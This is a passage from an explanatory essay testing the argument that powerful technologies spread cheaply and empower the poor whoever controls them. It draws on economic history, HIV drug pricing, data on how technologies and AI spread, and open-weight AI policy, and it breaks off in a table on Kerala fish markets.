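# Does the spread of a powerful technology empower the poor, whoever controls it? The diffusion argument and its critics

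## The diffusion argument and the two kinds of objection to it

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users to the rest of the world. Electric light, radio, the motor car and the mobile phone all began as goods for the wealthy or for large organisations and later reached people on ordinary incomes, though at very different speeds in different places. Economists, essayists and investors have generalised from this history that a powerful technology will get cheap, spread to almost everyone and strengthen disadvantaged people, regardless of who built it or owns it. This claim is the diffusion argument. If it is right, governments have little reason to worry about who owns a new technology, as long as nobody stops it from spreading.

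Some critics reply that access to a technology does not by itself bring anyone income, health or influence. Others reply that giving everyone a dangerous capability raises the risk of catastrophe. The dispute is older than the computer, and much of it concerns weapons and factory goods. It now also bears on whether companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) should publish their most powerful models or keep them on their own machines.

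"The poor" can mean people on low incomes or the countries where most of them live. A technology may reach a poor country but not spread beyond its capital city, so whether it empowers the poor can depend on which meaning is used.

### The argument as a chain of four claims

In its strongest form the argument runs as follows:

1. Price: sellers want more customers and imitators want a share of the market, so the technology gets cheaper.
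2. Spread: once it is cheap, the technology reaches poor people and poor countries.
3. Gain: people who have access use it to earn more, learn more or live better than they did before.
4. Power: people who are better equipped can bargain, compete, organise or resist more effectively, whoever owns the source of the technology.

Each claim depends on the ones before it, so the argument as a whole is weaker than any single claim. If each claim held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all four would hold together in only about 41 per cent of cases. But a technology may still be worth spreading if one of the claims fails. Someone who accepts the claims about price, spread and gain but doubts the one about power can still favour diffusion, because it makes poor people healthier or richer.

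The clause "whoever controls it" separates the argument from the milder observation that useful things tend to get cheaper. Anyone who includes it must hold that the owner's motives make no lasting difference, so that a greedy monopolist, an indifferent one and a government would all end up supplying the poor. They must also hold that the owner cannot take the benefit back later by raising the price, cutting off a customer or spying on what customers do. Finally, they must hold that what poor people gain outweighs the power the owner gains over them. A farmer with a mobile phone, for example, may get better prices for her crop but come to depend on the phone company. The simplest way to test whether ownership matters is to imagine that only the owner changes and ask whether poor people would end up with less.

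### Where the argument comes from

The part of the argument about price and spread has a long history. Mises Daily's *Luxuries into Necessities* (1980) credits the French sociologist Gabriel Tarde (1843–1904) with observing that an innovation enters the market as a luxury for an elite and gradually becomes something everyone considers a necessity. The article adds that this sometimes took centuries in earlier times.

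The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, supplied a mechanism that depends on what different people buy. Queen Elizabeth already owned silk stockings, he wrote, and the achievement of capitalism was to bring them within reach of factory girls in return for less and less work. Factories make goods for the masses, and those goods get cheaper, while the rich spend a larger share of their money on servants and handmade things, whose prices rise and fall with wages. Electric lighting, in Schumpeter's example, is of little benefit to someone who can pay for enough candles and for servants to attend to them. Suppose that factory goods halve in price and nothing else changes. A worker who spends 80 per cent of her budget on them now pays 60 per cent of what she used to for the same purchases, while a rich household that spends 30 per cent of its budget on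 them still pays 85 per cent. The worker has gained more, even though nobody's share of the national income has changed in money terms.

Schumpeter also addressed monopoly, and his argument is the most useful support for the claim that ownership does not matter. He measured the prices of the things workers buy in hours of labour and concluded that they had fallen at least as fast since the 1890s, when big business came to dominate manufacturing, as they had before. The most conspicuous progress came from large firms. He argued that the most important competition comes from new products and methods, which can destroy an established firm, and that the threat of it restrains even a business that is alone in its field. In the long run, he thought, such a firm will behave much as it would under competition "in many cases, though not in all". But a monopolist whom nobody could replace would not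 face this threat. Schumpeter's figures also come from the United States and England, and his factory girls had wages to spend, so we can learn little from his evidence about people without a steady income or countries without factories.

In *The Common Sense of Progress*, Friedrich Hayek (1960) extended the idea to relations between countries. He argued that the relatively poor in America and western Europe could afford cars, refrigerators and flights because richer people had bought them as luxuries and had in effect paid for the experiments. In his view, poor countries benefit from rich ones in the same way. They get knowledge for free that cost the rich countries a great deal, so they can reach the same level at a much smaller cost. After a period of rapid progress, those behind begin to advance faster than those in front, and the gap narrows.

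Hayek attached conditions of his own. Personal services can never become available to all, since not everyone can have a servant. Large gaps in the scale of incomes might justify the complaint that some people are too far ahead. And if the early winners turn their success into political power and hold everyone else back, the result is in his view no better than the stagnant egalitarian society he was arguing against. This last condition matters for the question of control, because Hayek accepts here that early owners may stop others from catching up. He expected diffusion to shift power between countries, but did not welcome all the effects. He thought the West's material success had given other peoples both the ambition to share it and the strength to wreck it if they felt cheated.

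The positive account of how cheap technology empowers the weak comes from a writer on the left, George Orwell. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, about ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, he asked why so few people were discussing how difficult such bombs were to make. He proposed as a general rule that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He therefore classed tanks, battleships and bombers as inherently tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as inherently democratic ones. Almost any country could produce a flintlock musket, and Orwell thought this had made the American and French revolutions possible. The later breech-loading rifle was more complex, but it was cheap and easy to smuggle, and it allowed Boers, Bulgarians,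 Abyssinians and Moroccans to fight for their independence, "sometimes with success".

Orwell presented this as a rule with exceptions and supported it with examples, but he did not count the armed revolts that failed. He also said that a simple weapon gives claws to the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". The state can buy rifles too, and in larger numbers. A low price is therefore not enough to make a weapon favour the rebel if the stronger side has an effective countermeasure.

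In the same essay, Orwell also warned about technologies other than weapons. People had once expected radio to promote international understanding, he noted, but it had become a means of insulating one nation from another. He did not explain why, but one reason is that households could afford receivers, while in many countries the state kept control of the transmitters. Radio became cheap and reached the masses, but the power went largely to whoever controlled the broadcasts.

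Orwell's closing remark resembles later criticism of diffusion. If the atomic bomb had turned out to be as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock, he wrote, it might have plunged the world back into barbarism, or it might have ended national sovereignty and the centralised police state. He did not say which he thought more likely. He believed that the real bomb was as hard to make as a battleship, so he predicted that two or three unconquerable super-states would divide the world between them.

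### Andreessen and the self-interest of owners

The best-known recent version of the argument is Marc Andreessen's essay about AI, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), published on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z. Andreessen responds to the fear, which he attributes to Marx, that the owners of AI will collect all the rewards while everyone else gets nothing. He argues that greed will lead owners to spread the technology. An owner gains nothing by keeping it to himself, and the largest possible market is the whole world, so he will cut the price until everyone can afford the product. Andreessen's model is Tesla, which planned to sell an expensive sports car first and then use the money to develop cheaper cars. He lists electricity, radio, computers, the internet, mobile phones and search engines as further cases in which "everyone gets the thing". He concludes that customers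 capture most of the value and are "empowered".

The appeal to greed is sound up to a point, but greed does not always lead to a low price. Suppose a seller can make each copy for $1 and has ten rich customers who would pay $100 and a hundred poor ones who would pay $5. If he must charge everyone the same, he makes a profit of $990 by selling at $100 to the rich alone and only $440 by selling at $5 to all, so it is in his interest to ignore the poor. If he can charge the two groups different prices, he makes $1,390 and serves everybody. Whether the poor are served therefore depends on how many of them there are, what they can pay and whether the seller can separate them from the rich. Software companies often can, for instance by offering a limited free version and a paid one. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promises AI on roughly these terms. Tesla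 shows the mechanism at work only among people who buy cars, which leaves out most of the world's poor.

Andreessen also moves almost directly from the claim that everyone gets the technology to the claim that everyone is empowered by it, although much can go wrong in between. He writes that his conclusion assumes AI companies "have to function in a free market", and his proposals oppose any government-protected cartel and ask that open-source AI be free to spread without regulatory barriers. The principal advocates of the price mechanism therefore all attach a condition about control: Schumpeter requires a possible challenger, Hayek requires leaders who do not use politics to hold others back, and Andreessen requires competition. The unconditional version, in which a secure monopolist serves the poor as well as anyone would, goes further than any of the three.

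### Two ways to object

In *Mythinformation in the high-tech era*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1984) criticised an earlier form of the argument, the promise by personal computer enthusiasts that cheap machines would equalise society. He found four assumptions in this promise: that people lack information, that information is knowledge, that knowledge is power, and that wider access to information therefore strengthens democracy and evens out social power. He disputed all of them. A library is of little use to someone who cannot read well, and the US Army was turning away recruits who could not follow its manuals. A citrus farmer who knows that frost is coming can protect his trees, but this knowledge gives him no political influence.

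Winner's sharpest point is that cheap computing makes everyone more capable without necessarily changing the balance of power. The Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that ruled the city for two months in 1871, had armed citizens but still lost to a larger and better-equipped army. A person with a home computer, he argued, is no more a match for the US National Security Agency than a person with a hang glider is for the US Air Force. He expected large corporations, public bureaucracies, intelligence agencies and armed forces to benefit most, because they were best placed to exploit each new possibility.

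This is a strong reply to anyone who expects computers to topple governments, but a weaker one to people with more modest hopes. Most people never need to defeat an intelligence agency, and a tool that can't do that may still help a tenant against a landlord or a small trader against a wholesaler. Winner himself allowed that a computerised society could become more equal, though not without deliberate effort.

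Other critics accept the whole chain but find the result alarming. Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, noted that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale facilities. He warned that in the twenty-first century, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would need none of these, so individuals and small groups could cause mass destruction with knowledge alone, by accident or on purpose. He called this a "terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalised the worry in his "vulnerable world" hypothesis. Some of Joy's forecasts have not come true. For example, he thought machines that build objects molecule by molecule were quite likely within twenty years. But his reasoning applies to any technology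 that is very destructive, needs no scarce ingredient and has no adequate defence.

Winner thinks that access to a technology gives ordinary people too little power to matter, while Joy fears that it gives a few of them far too much. A critic who holds both views must explain why the same tool would do little for a poor farmer but a lot for a terrorist. One possible explanation is that a technology needs complements to be useful, such as electricity, skills, credit or a working clinic. Building a livelihood may take many of these over many years, while wrecking something may take only a few of them, once. But terrorists lack money, skills and equipment too, so the explanation has to be checked case by case. Defenders of diffusion have the opposite problem, because the more they stress how much a technology will do for its users, the harder it is to dismiss what it will do for dangerous ones.

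Andreessen discusses five risks and concedes only one, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He answers that most such acts are already crimes, and that defenders can use AI as well.

### Why AI is a good test case

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists largely of numbers, called weights, that it has learned in training. *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner) describes them as the internal values that help determine how a model responds. Anyone who has the weights and a suitable computer can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online, so people can download, run and modify the model, though they may not receive everything else used to make it. Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, is an example. It can run without an internet connection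 on a home computer with a single consumer graphics chip, according to *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power* (Sunnetci, 2026). Under hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers and users send it requests, so the provider can monitor what they do, change the model or withdraw it. Restricted access means hosted access for approved users only, or no release at all.

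Because a developer can offer the same model either way, these options let us examine the clause about ownership almost in isolation. An open-weight model is like Orwell's rifle, because people keep it whatever its maker later decides. Hosted access is more like electricity from the grid, which may be cheap and useful but can still be cut off by the supplier. If poor people fare equally well under both, control matters as little as the diffusion argument implies.

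Both objections also apply to an AI developer's decision about whether to publish a model's weights. The skill of finding flaws in a hospital's software can be used to repair it or to break in. A developer who withholds the weights keeps some control over misuse, but also keeps power over everyone who relies on the service, and publishing them gives up both. The choice is hard because a technology made of knowledge needs no rare material like plutonium. Andreessen and Joy agree on this fact, but Joy finds it alarming, while Andreessen takes it as proof that trying to stop the spread would require a tyranny.

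That is only half true of AI. Training the most powerful models takes large data centres and more money than most organisations have, so under Orwell's rule they are like the battleship. But copying a finished model taklittle more than a download, which makes it more like the bicycle. While the weights are private, anyone who wants to own a comparable model has to build or steal one. Once the weights are public, people can have the model without paying to train it, though they still have to pay for the computers that run it.

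## How prices fall and technologies reach poor countries

A monopolist's best price depends partly on what each extra copy costs to make, so cheaper copying lowers the price, but not all the way to what the poorest buyers can afford. Suppose that one company sells a water filter, that nobody will pay more than $100 for it, and that every dollar off the price brings in one more customer. If a filter costs $40 to make, the company earns most by charging $70. If better machinery cuts the cost to $20, its best price falls to $60. The company passes on half of the saving even without a rival, because selling to people who would pay between $60 and $70 now earns it more than it loses by charging everyone else less. But even if filters cost nothing to make, the company would still charge $50, too much for half of its possible customers.

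A bigger market lowers prices less than Andreessen's appeal to a worldwide market suggests. If the number of customers of every kind doubles, the company sells twice as many filters at the same $60. A bigger market does spread the cost of development over more buyers, which makes it worth developing some products that would otherwise have lost money, and it attracts imitators. Imitation is the strongest of these pressures, because once several rivals can make the filter for $20, the price moves towards $20 whatever the original company would prefer.

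A monopolist can also serve the poor through price discrimination, which means charging them less than the rich. Setting a different price in each country works only if the cheap goods stay where they were sold. A drug company that charges $100 in Malawi and $10,000 in Germany has to stop traders from buying pills in Malawi and reselling them in Germany, and German insurers may ask why they pay a hundred times as much. A company that fears either problem may charge a high price everywhere and lose its sales in the poor country.

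### How much of the value innovators keep

The economist Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated how much of the value of new technology American companies had kept as profit and how much had gone to their customers in lower prices. His model starts with a competitive industry in which every firm can make a product at cost C₀ and sells it at that price. An inventor then finds a way to make it at a lower cost, C₁, and keeps a share α of the saving. The new price is

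P₁ = C₁ + α(C₀ − C₁)

An innovation's appropriability, α, is the share of its value to society that the innovator keeps as profit. If α is 7 per cent and the cost of making a product falls from $10 to $8, the price falls to $8.14. The innovator makes 14 cents on each unit and the customer saves $1.86.

This share shrinks over time as patents expire, competitors copy the invention or work around it, and better products appear. Nordhaus assumes that it decays at a constant rate λ, so that after θ years the innovator keeps αe^(−λθ). With α at 7 per cent and λ at 20 per cent a year, the innovator keeps about 2.6 per cent of the saving after five years and less than 1 per cent after ten. If productivity grows at a steady rate h, new innovations keep adding profits while the profits on old ones fade, and the industry's extra profit margin settles at

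μ = αh / (λ − h)

Official statistics contain profit margins and productivity growth but not α, the share of the gains that innovators keep, so Nordhaus inferred α from the other two. If innovators kept a large share, profit margins would rise noticeably whenever productivity grew faster. He measured this relationship for American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001 in eight different ways. This gave values of α between about 6 and 10 per cent, and he took 7 per cent as his central estimate. He could not estimate the decay rate from the same data, so he set it at 20 per cent, which is consistent with how quickly companies let their patents lapse.

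Suppose an innovation saves society $100 in its first year. Nordhaus assumes 3 per cent annual economic growth and discounts future profits at 10 per cent a year. If the saving grows with the economy, all current and future savings are worth 100 / (0.10 − 0.03), or about $1,430 today. The innovator's profit starts at $7 and also grows with the economy, but it erodes by 20 per cent a year, so it is worth 7 / (0.10 + 0.20 − 0.03), or about $26. This is 1.8 per cent of the value of the savings. Nordhaus's main result is 2.2 per cent, and his alternative estimates run from 1.3 to 3.3 per cent. The calculation above also gives 2.2 per cent if α is 8.3 per cent, the average of his eight estimates, instead of 7.

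This is good evidence for part of the diffusion argument. Over half a century, in a country full of large and profitable companies, almost all the measured value of new technology went to people other than the innovators. But the result depends on innovators losing control. If their profits never faded, they would keep the full 7 per cent. Even that figure comes from an economy in which most firms had rivals, so it is a poor guide to how much an owner whom nobody can imitate would keep.

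The 2.2 per cent covers only profit above the normal return on investment and risk, so a company that spends a billion dollars on research and earns an ordinary return counts as having kept nothing. It is also an average over very different industries. A summary of the paper, NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), contrasts weather forecasting, where the public gets the benefit of new knowledge directly, with pharmaceuticals, where strong patents may let producers capture a large part of it. The estimate of α also depends on the assumed decay rate. It falls to between 1.5 and 5.2 per cent at a decay rate of 10 per cent a year and rises to between 14 and 21 per cent at 40 per cent, though total innovation profits remain a tiny share of output in every case.

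Two further limits matter more for the poor. In the model, the old product caps the price of the new one, since nobody will pay more for shoes just because a new machine made them, but the first drug to stop a fatal disease has no older product to cap its price. The calculation also measures value in dollars across American business, so it leaves out anyone who could not afford the product, and its result would be much the same if the technology never reached a poor country.

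### HIV drugs and the cost of delay

HIV drugs worked and the need for them was enormous, but their price depended on who was allowed to make them. Patients in rich countries began to receive a combination of three antiretroviral drugs in late 1996, according to *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa*. The combination turned a fatal infection into a manageable one. *Driving a decade of change* ('t Hoen, Berger and colleagues, 2011) reports that the combination cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient per year and came mostly from the companies that held the patents. In 2000, only about one in a thousand people with HIV in Africa had treatment.

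India did not grant patents on medicines until 2005, so Indian companies could legally make copies. In early 2001 one of them, Cipla, offered a three-drug AIDS combination for $350 a year, when the patent holders' lowest public price for the same drugs was about $1,000. *Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest*, a review of access to drugs, later found prices of $140 from Indian makers and $500 from leading Western firms. In *The Ten Consequences of AIDS Treatment Delayed, Deferred, or Denied*, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières puts the fall in price over the decade after 2000 at more than 99 per cent and credits competition between manufacturers.

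Five patent holders had already announced discounts for poor countries in May 2000, but each country had to negotiate its own, and the prices did not follow ability to pay. *Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest* shows that in May 2001 a year's supply of one combination cost $12,569 in Haiti, the poorest country in the Americas, and $1,416 in Brazil, which was making its own versions of drugs that had no patent there. A year later the price in Haiti had fallen to $1,484, but El Salvador was still paying $5,583. *A win-win solution?*, a study of charging different countries different prices, cites a review of more than 7,000 purchases by developing countries between 2002 and 2007. For 15 of 18 HIV drugs, the patent holders' special prices were between 23 and 498 per cent higher than those of generic copies. Price discrimination did help, since $1,000 is far less than $10,000, but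 competition cut prices much further.

Governments and campaigners had to fight for that competition. In 1998, 41 drug companies and their trade body sued South Africa over a law meant to make cheap medicines easier to obtain, and dropped the case only in April 2001, after a worldwide outcry. That November, World Trade Organization members declared that countries could interpret patent rules to protect public health. Poor countries began buying on a large scale once donors supplied the money, and 't Hoen and colleagues report that by 2008 generics made up 95 per cent by volume of donor-funded HIV drugs. Poor countries therefore waited more than four years for a cheap offer and about seven before they could buy in quantity.

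Estimates of how many people died because of the delay are rough. The United Nations programme on HIV/AIDS, UNAIDS (2024), says that 12 million people in Africa died waiting for the drugs in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The figure comes from a press statement that gives no method, and price was not the only cause of those deaths. UN agencies, academics and major donors had argued for spending on prevention instead of treatment, partly because treatment was so expensive and partly because they doubted that it was wise in poor countries. In South Africa, *Lost Benefits* (2008) estimates that more than 330,000 people died between 2000 and 2005 because the country did not carry out a feasible treatment programme in time. Cheaper drugs alone would not have saved them. Still, if high prices caused even a tenth of the deaths that UNAIDS counts, more than a million people died because of them.

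Defenders of patents can reply that there would have been nothing to copy if companies had not expected to profit from their research. This is a good reason for high prices in rich countries, where the profits came from, and it fits Hayek's view that rich buyers pay for the experiments. But it does little to justify charging $12,569 in Haiti, where few people could pay that much and companies would have lost little revenue by charging less.

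By mid-2026, a record 32.1 million people were receiving HIV treatment, while 8.9 million still lacked it, according to allAfrica's *'Science is Not the Problem'*. Supporters of the diffusion argument can fairly cite that record. But it mattered who controlled the drugs. They became cheap when other companies could make them, and people died in the meantime.

Drug companies have since become more willing to let others make their products. The Independent's *Generic drugs bring down costs in poorest countries* reports that Gilead, a large American maker of HIV drugs, licensed Indian producers for a 5 per cent royalty, while its competitor ViiV charged none. ONE's *The unwelcome spectres at this year’s International AIDS Conference* reports that companies used to wait for the results of final trials before signing manufacturing deals, but that this is changing.

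Gilead's newer drug lenacapavir can prevent HIV infection as well as treat it. As a treatment it has cost more than $28,000 a year in the United States, but researchers cited by UNAIDS expect a generic version to cost $35 to $46. Gilead has licensed six manufacturers to supply 120 countries, according to *HIV drug access crisis persists despite trial success*, an opinion article. This is price discrimination by licence. Countries left off the list must pay Gilead's price or find a way around the patent. UNAIDS (2026) was still calling in April for faster generic production and licences for more manufacturers, particularly in Africa.

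### How technologies spread over two centuries

HIV drugs may be an unusual case, because patents are stronger in medicine than in most industries. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) studied 25 major technologies in 139 countries, from the spinning machines of the 1770s to the internet. They distinguished the adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, from intensity of use, which is how much the country uses the technology once it has arrived.

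To distinguish late arrival from sparing use, Comin and Mestieri compared curves showing how each country's use of a technology grew over time relative to the size of its economy. The curves have much the same shape everywhere, rising steeply at first and then flattening. Late arrival moves the whole curve to the right, while sparing use that persists for many years lowers it. Records often begin after the technology arrived, but the arrival date can still be estimated from the curve's shape, because a curve flattens fastest soon after arrival. Comin and Mestieri took the common shape of most curves from the long records of the United States, Britain and France. They then fitted it to the other countries, allowing for richer economies buying more of everything. They kept the 1,189 pairs of a country and a technology, out of 1,841, that gave a plausible and precise arrival date.

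The average lag was 42 years. The table shows some of their results. Its last column compares the average country in their sample with the average of 17 rich countries, which they call Western although the group includes Japan.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) | Intensity of use (Western level = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75 |
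| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 57 | 30 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

Adoption lags have shortened everywhere, and faster outside the West. On Comin and Mestieri's trend lines, a technology invented in 1820 reached the average non-Western country about 42 years later than the average Western one. For a technology invented in 1983, the gap was about three years. This supports Hayek's expectation that latecomers would catch up, at least in getting hold of the technology.

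Countries have diverged, however, in how intensively they use technologies. Comin and Mestieri estimate that non-Western countries use the average technology about half as intensively as Western ones, and that the gap is wider for newer technologies than for those of 200 years ago. But the newest technologies do not have the largest gaps. As the table shows, countries differ more in their use of cars and tractors than in their use of personal computers, mobile phones or the internet.

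Comin and Mestieri then built a model to estimate how much these patterns affect income. In it, all countries draw on the same stream of inventions and differ only in how late they adopt them and how much they use them. By their figures, average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times the non-Western average in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000, so the gap grew by a factor of about 3.9. In the model it grows by a factor of 2.95, so they attribute about 75 per cent of the growth in the gap to diffusion. Late arrival accounts for about half of the growth in the gap during the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, lower intensity of use explains why the gap kept growing even though technologies were arriving sooner. The model implies that the income gap in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820 if intensity of use had not diverged.

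The 75 per cent figure comes from an accounting exercise and does not show that more technology alone would have closed the gap. Low use may reflect bad roads, expensive credit, taxes or powerful groups that block a rival technology, and Comin and Mestieri do not try to determine which. Poverty itself could also reduce use by more than their adjustment for income allows. When they tested this by letting demand for technology rise faster than income, the divergence shrank only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.44 per cent a year. Their data are also national totals, so a country can score well on mobile phones even if its poorest villages have none.

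These results show that a technology can reach almost every country quickly and still leave poor countries further behind, because richer countries use more of it. Poor countries may use less because they lack complements such as electricity and skills, which affect both how many people have access and how much they gain from it.

### Who uses AI

AI has reached most countries much faster than earlier technologies did. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* counts more than 1.2 billion users in under three years, a faster start than the internet, the personal computer or the smartphone had. Adoption lags once lasted generations, but they have almost disappeared for AI because anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use it. The difference between rich and poor countries now lies in how many people use it.

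Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 27.5 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North, broadly the richer countries, used a generative AI product in early 2026, compared with 15.4 per cent in the Global South. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) reports that Microsoft's estimates for the second quarter were 28.8 and 16.2 per cent.

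| Period | North (%) | South (%) | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio of North to South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the divide as widening, as its *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) did when the gap passed ten points. The gap has grown in percentage points, but the ratio between North and South has barely changed. Over the period in the table, use grew by 26 per cent in the North and 24 per cent in the South. In the second quarter of 2026 it grew slightly faster in the South, by 5.2 per cent against 4.7. When two groups grow at the same rate from different starting points, the gap in points widens until the leading group begins to run out of new users, so a widening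 gap at this stage does not show that the South is failing to catch up. The figures do not show that it is catching up either, and in mid-2026 its use was still well below the level the North had reached a year earlier.

Much of the gap is associated with internet access. Microsoft puts the share of people online at 90.1 per cent in the North and 65.7 per cent in the South. Dividing AI users by people online gives about 31 per cent in the North and 23 per cent in the South, a ratio of 1.3 instead of 1.8. The adjustment is rough, because the internet figures are older and cover all ages, but it suggests that a cheaper AI service would not help a large share of the people without one, because they are not online.

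The averages also hide large differences between countries. The United Arab Emirates leads the world at 73.3 per cent, followed by Singapore at 64.3. The United States, where many of the leading models come from, ranked 21st in early 2026 at 31.3 per cent. According to Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica*, Colombia reached 25.9 per cent in the second quarter, Mexico 21.4 and Brazil 20.2. Countries can use the technology widely without building it at home, as the diffusion argument would predict.

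Microsoft's method has weaknesses. It starts with anonymous data on the use of the company's own products and adjusts for device and operating-system market shares, internet access and population. It counts anyone who used an AI tool during the period, so a student who asked one question counts as much as a programmer who works with AI all day. Comin and Mestieri's history suggests that how much people use a technology can matter more than whether they have tried it, but Microsoft's figures do not measure the amount of use. They also miss some newer services. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* reports that Microsoft's next edition will cover more of them and that this should raise China's figure in particular.

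Other sources give a more favourable picture of some poor countries. Nairametrics' *Microsoft warns Africa risks becoming AI consumer, cites weak adoption* (2026) reports a World Bank finding that formal businesses in Nigeria have adopted AI at levels comparable to those in the United States. However, many Nigerians on low incomes work outside formal, registered businesses. The same article mentions a Google and Ipsos survey that put the global average of AI use at 62 per cent, more than three times Microsoft's figure. Because these estimates differ so much, the trend within one series is more informative than any single level.

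### What AI costs

Whether AI is getting cheaper depends on which price one measures. The price of a fixed level of capability, such as that of last year's best model, falls when engineers find ways to run models on less hardware, when chips improve and when competitors offer something equivalent. The price of the best model available may stay high, because its developer can charge more until competitors catch up. A shopkeeper who wants help with her accounts benefits when a fixed level of capability gets cheaper, even if the newest models remain expensive. A small software company may not benefit if it competes for contracts with firms that use the newest models.

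Imitation appears to be lowering the price of AI, as it did for HIV drugs, and with fewer legal obstacles. According to Blu Radio, Microsoft says in its report for the second quarter of 2026 that open-weight models are lowering costs and making AI easier to adapt to local needs. The Decoder cites Microsoft data showing that use of the open-weight models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is two to four times higher in Africa than elsewhere. This pattern fits Nordhaus's account, in which customers gain because the innovator's lead does not last. It gives less support to the idea that a secure monopolist would have cut prices just as far.

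A technology that is cheap to copy can still cost money to use. Nordhaus noted that imitating the Encyclopaedia Britannica had once required a large team of scholars and editors, whereas by 2004 people could read online encyclopaedias for nothing. Showing an online encyclopaedia to one more reader costs almost nothing, but an AI model needs a computer and electricity for every answer, even when its weights are free. Even as the price per word falls, a task can cost more if the model works on it for hours. Chips also cost about the same in Lagos as in London, so the same bill takes up more of a Nigerian customer's income. A student who asks a few questions a day may never notice the cost, but a rural clinic that wants a model to check every patient's records would have to budget for it.

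## When access makes poor people better off

Whether poor people gain from a technology that has reached them depends largely on which of the other things needed to benefit from it they lack. Suppose that each day a clinic can diagnose 40 malaria patients, has medicine for 25 and has enough nurses to treat 60. It can treat only 25. If an AI model doubles the number of diagnoses to 80, the clinic still treats 25, whereas extra medicine would let it treat 40. Economists call the shortage of medicine the binding constraint because it currently sets the limit. Once the clinic has medicine for 100 patients, diagnosis becomes the binding constraint, and the AI model raises the number treated from 40 to 60, the most the nurses can treat.

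Real clinics are less rigid than this. With better diagnosis, the nurses could at least give the 25 doses to the patients who need them most, so information has some value even when goods are scarce. But the example shows why the same tool can do a great deal in one place and nothing in another. It also shows how a technology could help the poor more than the rich, since a clinic that has medicine but no doctor may gain a lot from a diagnosis that would add little in a hospital full of specialists.

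### Technology as an amplifier

The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama argues in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011) that technology multiplies what people can already do and want to do, and cannot make up for missing ability or intent. If a technology raises everyone's earnings by half, someone who earned $2 a day now earns $3, and someone who earned $20 now earns $30. The gap between them has grown from $18 to $27, even though both have the same technology.

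The richer person in this example still earns ten times as much as the poorer one, so multiplication alone does not make the rich proportionately richer. Toyama thinks the rich do gain proportionately more, for three reasons. They can afford more technology, and companies design it for them. They have more education, confidence and useful contacts, so they get more out of the same device. And people differ in what they want to use it for. Surveys of villages with a shared computer found that young men used it mostly for games and films. Toyama does not blame them, since well-paid office workers also look for entertainment after a long day.

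Toyama illustrates the second reason with a thought experiment. A university researcher and a very poor farmer each get a computer with an internet connection and 24 hours to raise money for charity. The researcher will raise far more, although the equipment is identical. Toyama also cites Mark Warschauer, who found that computers improved teaching in well-run schools but did nothing for struggling ones, or made them worse.

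A reply to Toyama in Boston Review accepts that most technology projects in poor countries fail, but points out that most projects in Silicon Valley fail too. On this view, the test is whether a few successes are large enough to outweigh the failures.

Skills and contacts are complements too, so the two accounts overlap, but they differ on who should gain most. The poor should if a technology supplies something they lack and the rich already have, while the most able should if it mainly multiplies ability.

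### Mobile phones and the fishermen of Kerala

On 14 January 1997, eleven fishermen at the beach market in Badagara, in the south Indian state of Kerala, found no buyers left and dumped their sardines in the sea. At two markets within 15 kilometres, 27 buyers were about to go home without any fish, and the price was almost 10 rupees (about 28 US cents) a kilogram. In *The Digital Provide*, Jensen (2007) calculated that an average boat at Badagara could have made as much as 3,400 rupees (about $94) more profit by selling there, even after paying for the extra fuel. But most markets closed at eight in the morning, a boat could usually reach only one of them, and nobody at sea knew which one to choose.

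Mobile phone service arrived along the coast in stages between 1997 and 2001, and the signal reached 20 to 25 kilometres out to sea, far enough for most fishing. Jensen followed 15 markets in three regions that got phones at different times. He compared places that had phones with places that didn't yet, to separate the effect of phones from changes along the whole coast, such as a better fishing season. The table shows how often sardine prices in two markets in the same region differed by more than the cost of the fuel to sail between them, a sign that fishermen were missing a profitable trip.

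| Region | Before phones (%) | Phones in first region only (%) | Phones in first two regions (%) | Phones in all three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to get phones | 54 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Second | 57 | 55 | 6 | 5 |
| Third | 60 | 58 | 58 | 8 |

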